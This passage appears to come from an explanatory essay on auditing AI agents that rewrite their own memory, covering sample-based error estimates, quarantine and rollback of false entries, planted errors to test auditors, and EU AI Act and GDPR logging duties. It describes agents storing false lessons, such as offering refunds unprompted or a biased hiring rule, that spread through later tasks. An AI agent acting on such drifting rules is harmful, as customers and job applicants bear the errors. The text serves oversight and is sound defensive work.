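An auditor who recognizes only half of the bad entries has to read about twice as many entries to have the same chance of catching one as an auditor who recognizes them all. The size of the memory hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 150 entries is about as informative for a memory of a million entries as for one of ten thousand.

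Checking a sample of entries gives an estimate of the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. If 200 of 10,000 entries are false, an auditor who reads 150 will come across three of them on average, and the other 197 will remain. If the auditor reliably recognises false entries, finding none in 150 would be fairly good evidence that no more than about 2% are false.

Sampling entries equally also doesn't account for how often the agent uses each one. If the refund lesson is one of 1,000 entries, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it. Suppose the auditor instead picks 50 recent tasks at random and reads every entry that was in the agent's context during those tasks. If the lesson appeared in 10% of tasks, the auditor has a 99.5% chance of seeing it. This method suits errors that spread through frequent use. An owner can also take an equal sample, which is better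 for checking rarely used safety rules.

An auditor also needs enough material to repeat what the agent did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems for automated research and found that 83% had released their code. Only 38% had released the execution records or random seeds (the starting numbers that make a random process repeatable) needed to reproduce a run.

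### Quarantine and rollback

An auditor who suspects an entry should be able to quarantine it, meaning the software keeps the entry but stops putting it in the agent's context. New entries could also start in quarantine and be used only after a check. In the branching model above, a quarantined false rule has no successors because it guides no tasks.

Removing the rule's descendants takes more judgement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. A rollback can use this distinction as follows:

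1. Quarantine the false entry and every entry the agent wrote under its influence.
2. For each of these descendants, look for evidence that doesn't depend on the false entry.
3. Restore the entries that have such evidence, and correct or delete the others.
4. Keep the affected transcripts out of future consolidation, then run the fixed test questions again.

The only support for "Offer the refund before the customer asks" is the refund lesson and the conversations that lesson shaped, so the owner should delete that entry. The agent may also have had the refund lesson in context when it wrote "kettles from the March delivery have faulty lids", but this entry can stay if the supplier's own returns show the same fault.

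This works only if the records include both kinds of link. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete chain of such records, so there is little evidence about how accurately current agents could support a selective rollback.

### Objections and replies

An outside check of 150 entries takes five hours at two minutes each, and checking every entry before it is written would slow the agent down. Lam and colleagues suggest letting some updates take effect at once and correcting them later in the background. The agent may act on a false entry before it is corrected, so the shop should allow this only for entries that can do little harm. A note that a customer prefers email can be checked in the monthly sample, but a rule about who may receive an address should not take effect until it is approved.

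A reference record can also be wrong. If the manufacturer's page describes last year's guarantee, a strict gate would reject a memory that correctly gives the current one. Lam and colleagues give the example of a customer who has moved house and whose new address contradicts the one on file. Even measurements can mislead. Ding and colleagues describe a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. When a new entry conflicts with a reference, it is therefore sensible to quarantine the entry and find out which of the two is out of date. Each reference also needs a date and a named person who can correct it.

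An auditing model may share the agent's errors, as the correlated mistakes described earlier suggest, and a person may approve entries out of habit. The owner can measure both problems by planting known errors in the sample. If an auditor catches 14 of 20 planted errors, it catches an estimated 70% of errors, although with so few planted, the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. If the same auditor finds three false entries among 150 real ones, adjusting for the errors it probably missed raises the estimated error rate from 2% to 2.9%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because obvious ones will make the auditor seem more accurate than it is. A reviewer is less likely to approve entries out of habit if the software asks for a verdict before showing the agent's.

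People may agree on every fact and still disagree about how to judge a system. TAME's combined score for trustworthiness gives each question equal weight, so subjects with more questions count more. After the science tasks, GPT-5.2's combined score was slightly higher with TAME than with ReasoningBank (80.7% to 79.8%), but its privacy score was much lower (60.8% to 81.0%). Someone who cares most about privacy could reasonably prefer ReasoningBank despite its lower combined score. Publishing the separate scores shows people what they disagree about, even if it doesn't settle the dispute. The owner can then hear from the people who would be harmed by each kind of failure and decide which failures no improvement elsewhere can offset.

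An auditor who can only write reports may be unable to stop an error from spreading. The shop could let the auditor quarantine any entry immediately but require the owner's agreement to delete or restore it. The auditor should not be able to write new entries, because anyone with that power could also introduce errors. A false alarm can still do harm, for example if the auditor quarantines a correct safety rule, so the software should then fall back on the last approved version of that rule.

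### What the law asks of agent records

The logging duty for high-risk systems in Article 12 of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028.

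An agent that screens job applicants would usually fall within these rules. Ben of the software company Grepture points out that, under Article 26(6), a company that uses such an agent will have to keep its logs for at least six months. That may be too short to reveal gradual drift, because a rule that loosens a little every month for two years will look almost stable in six months of logs.

Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, a provider must give the competent national authority access to logs under its control when the authority makes a reasoned request. People whose data an agent stores have a separate right under the GDPR to get a copy of that data, whether or not the system is high-risk.

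Two technical standards are meant to explain how to keep such logs. Neither was final as of June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as a set of common capabilities and requirements for logging events. The European draft, as VDE summarises it, covers which events to log and how to monitor a system in use. Both concern AI systems in general rather than agents that rewrite their memory. A change to an agent's memory could well count as an event worth logging, depending on how the provider assesses the risks.

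The logging duty does not require anyone to check that a new entry is true. The recruitment agent could record the lesson "applicants with career breaks perform badly", date it, sign it and keep it for six months without anyone comparing it with the evidence. Article 15 of the AI Act applies more directly to content because it requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate. If these systems continue to learn in use, their developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. The refund loop fits that description well, but it is debatable whether an agent with fixed weights and a changing memory "continues to learn" in the legal sense. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the logging duty.

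The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If the shop agent's memory wrongly records that Mr Lind broke his own kettle, he can ask the shop to correct it. He has no similar right over the lesson "refunds please customers", because it isn't about him or any other identifiable person.
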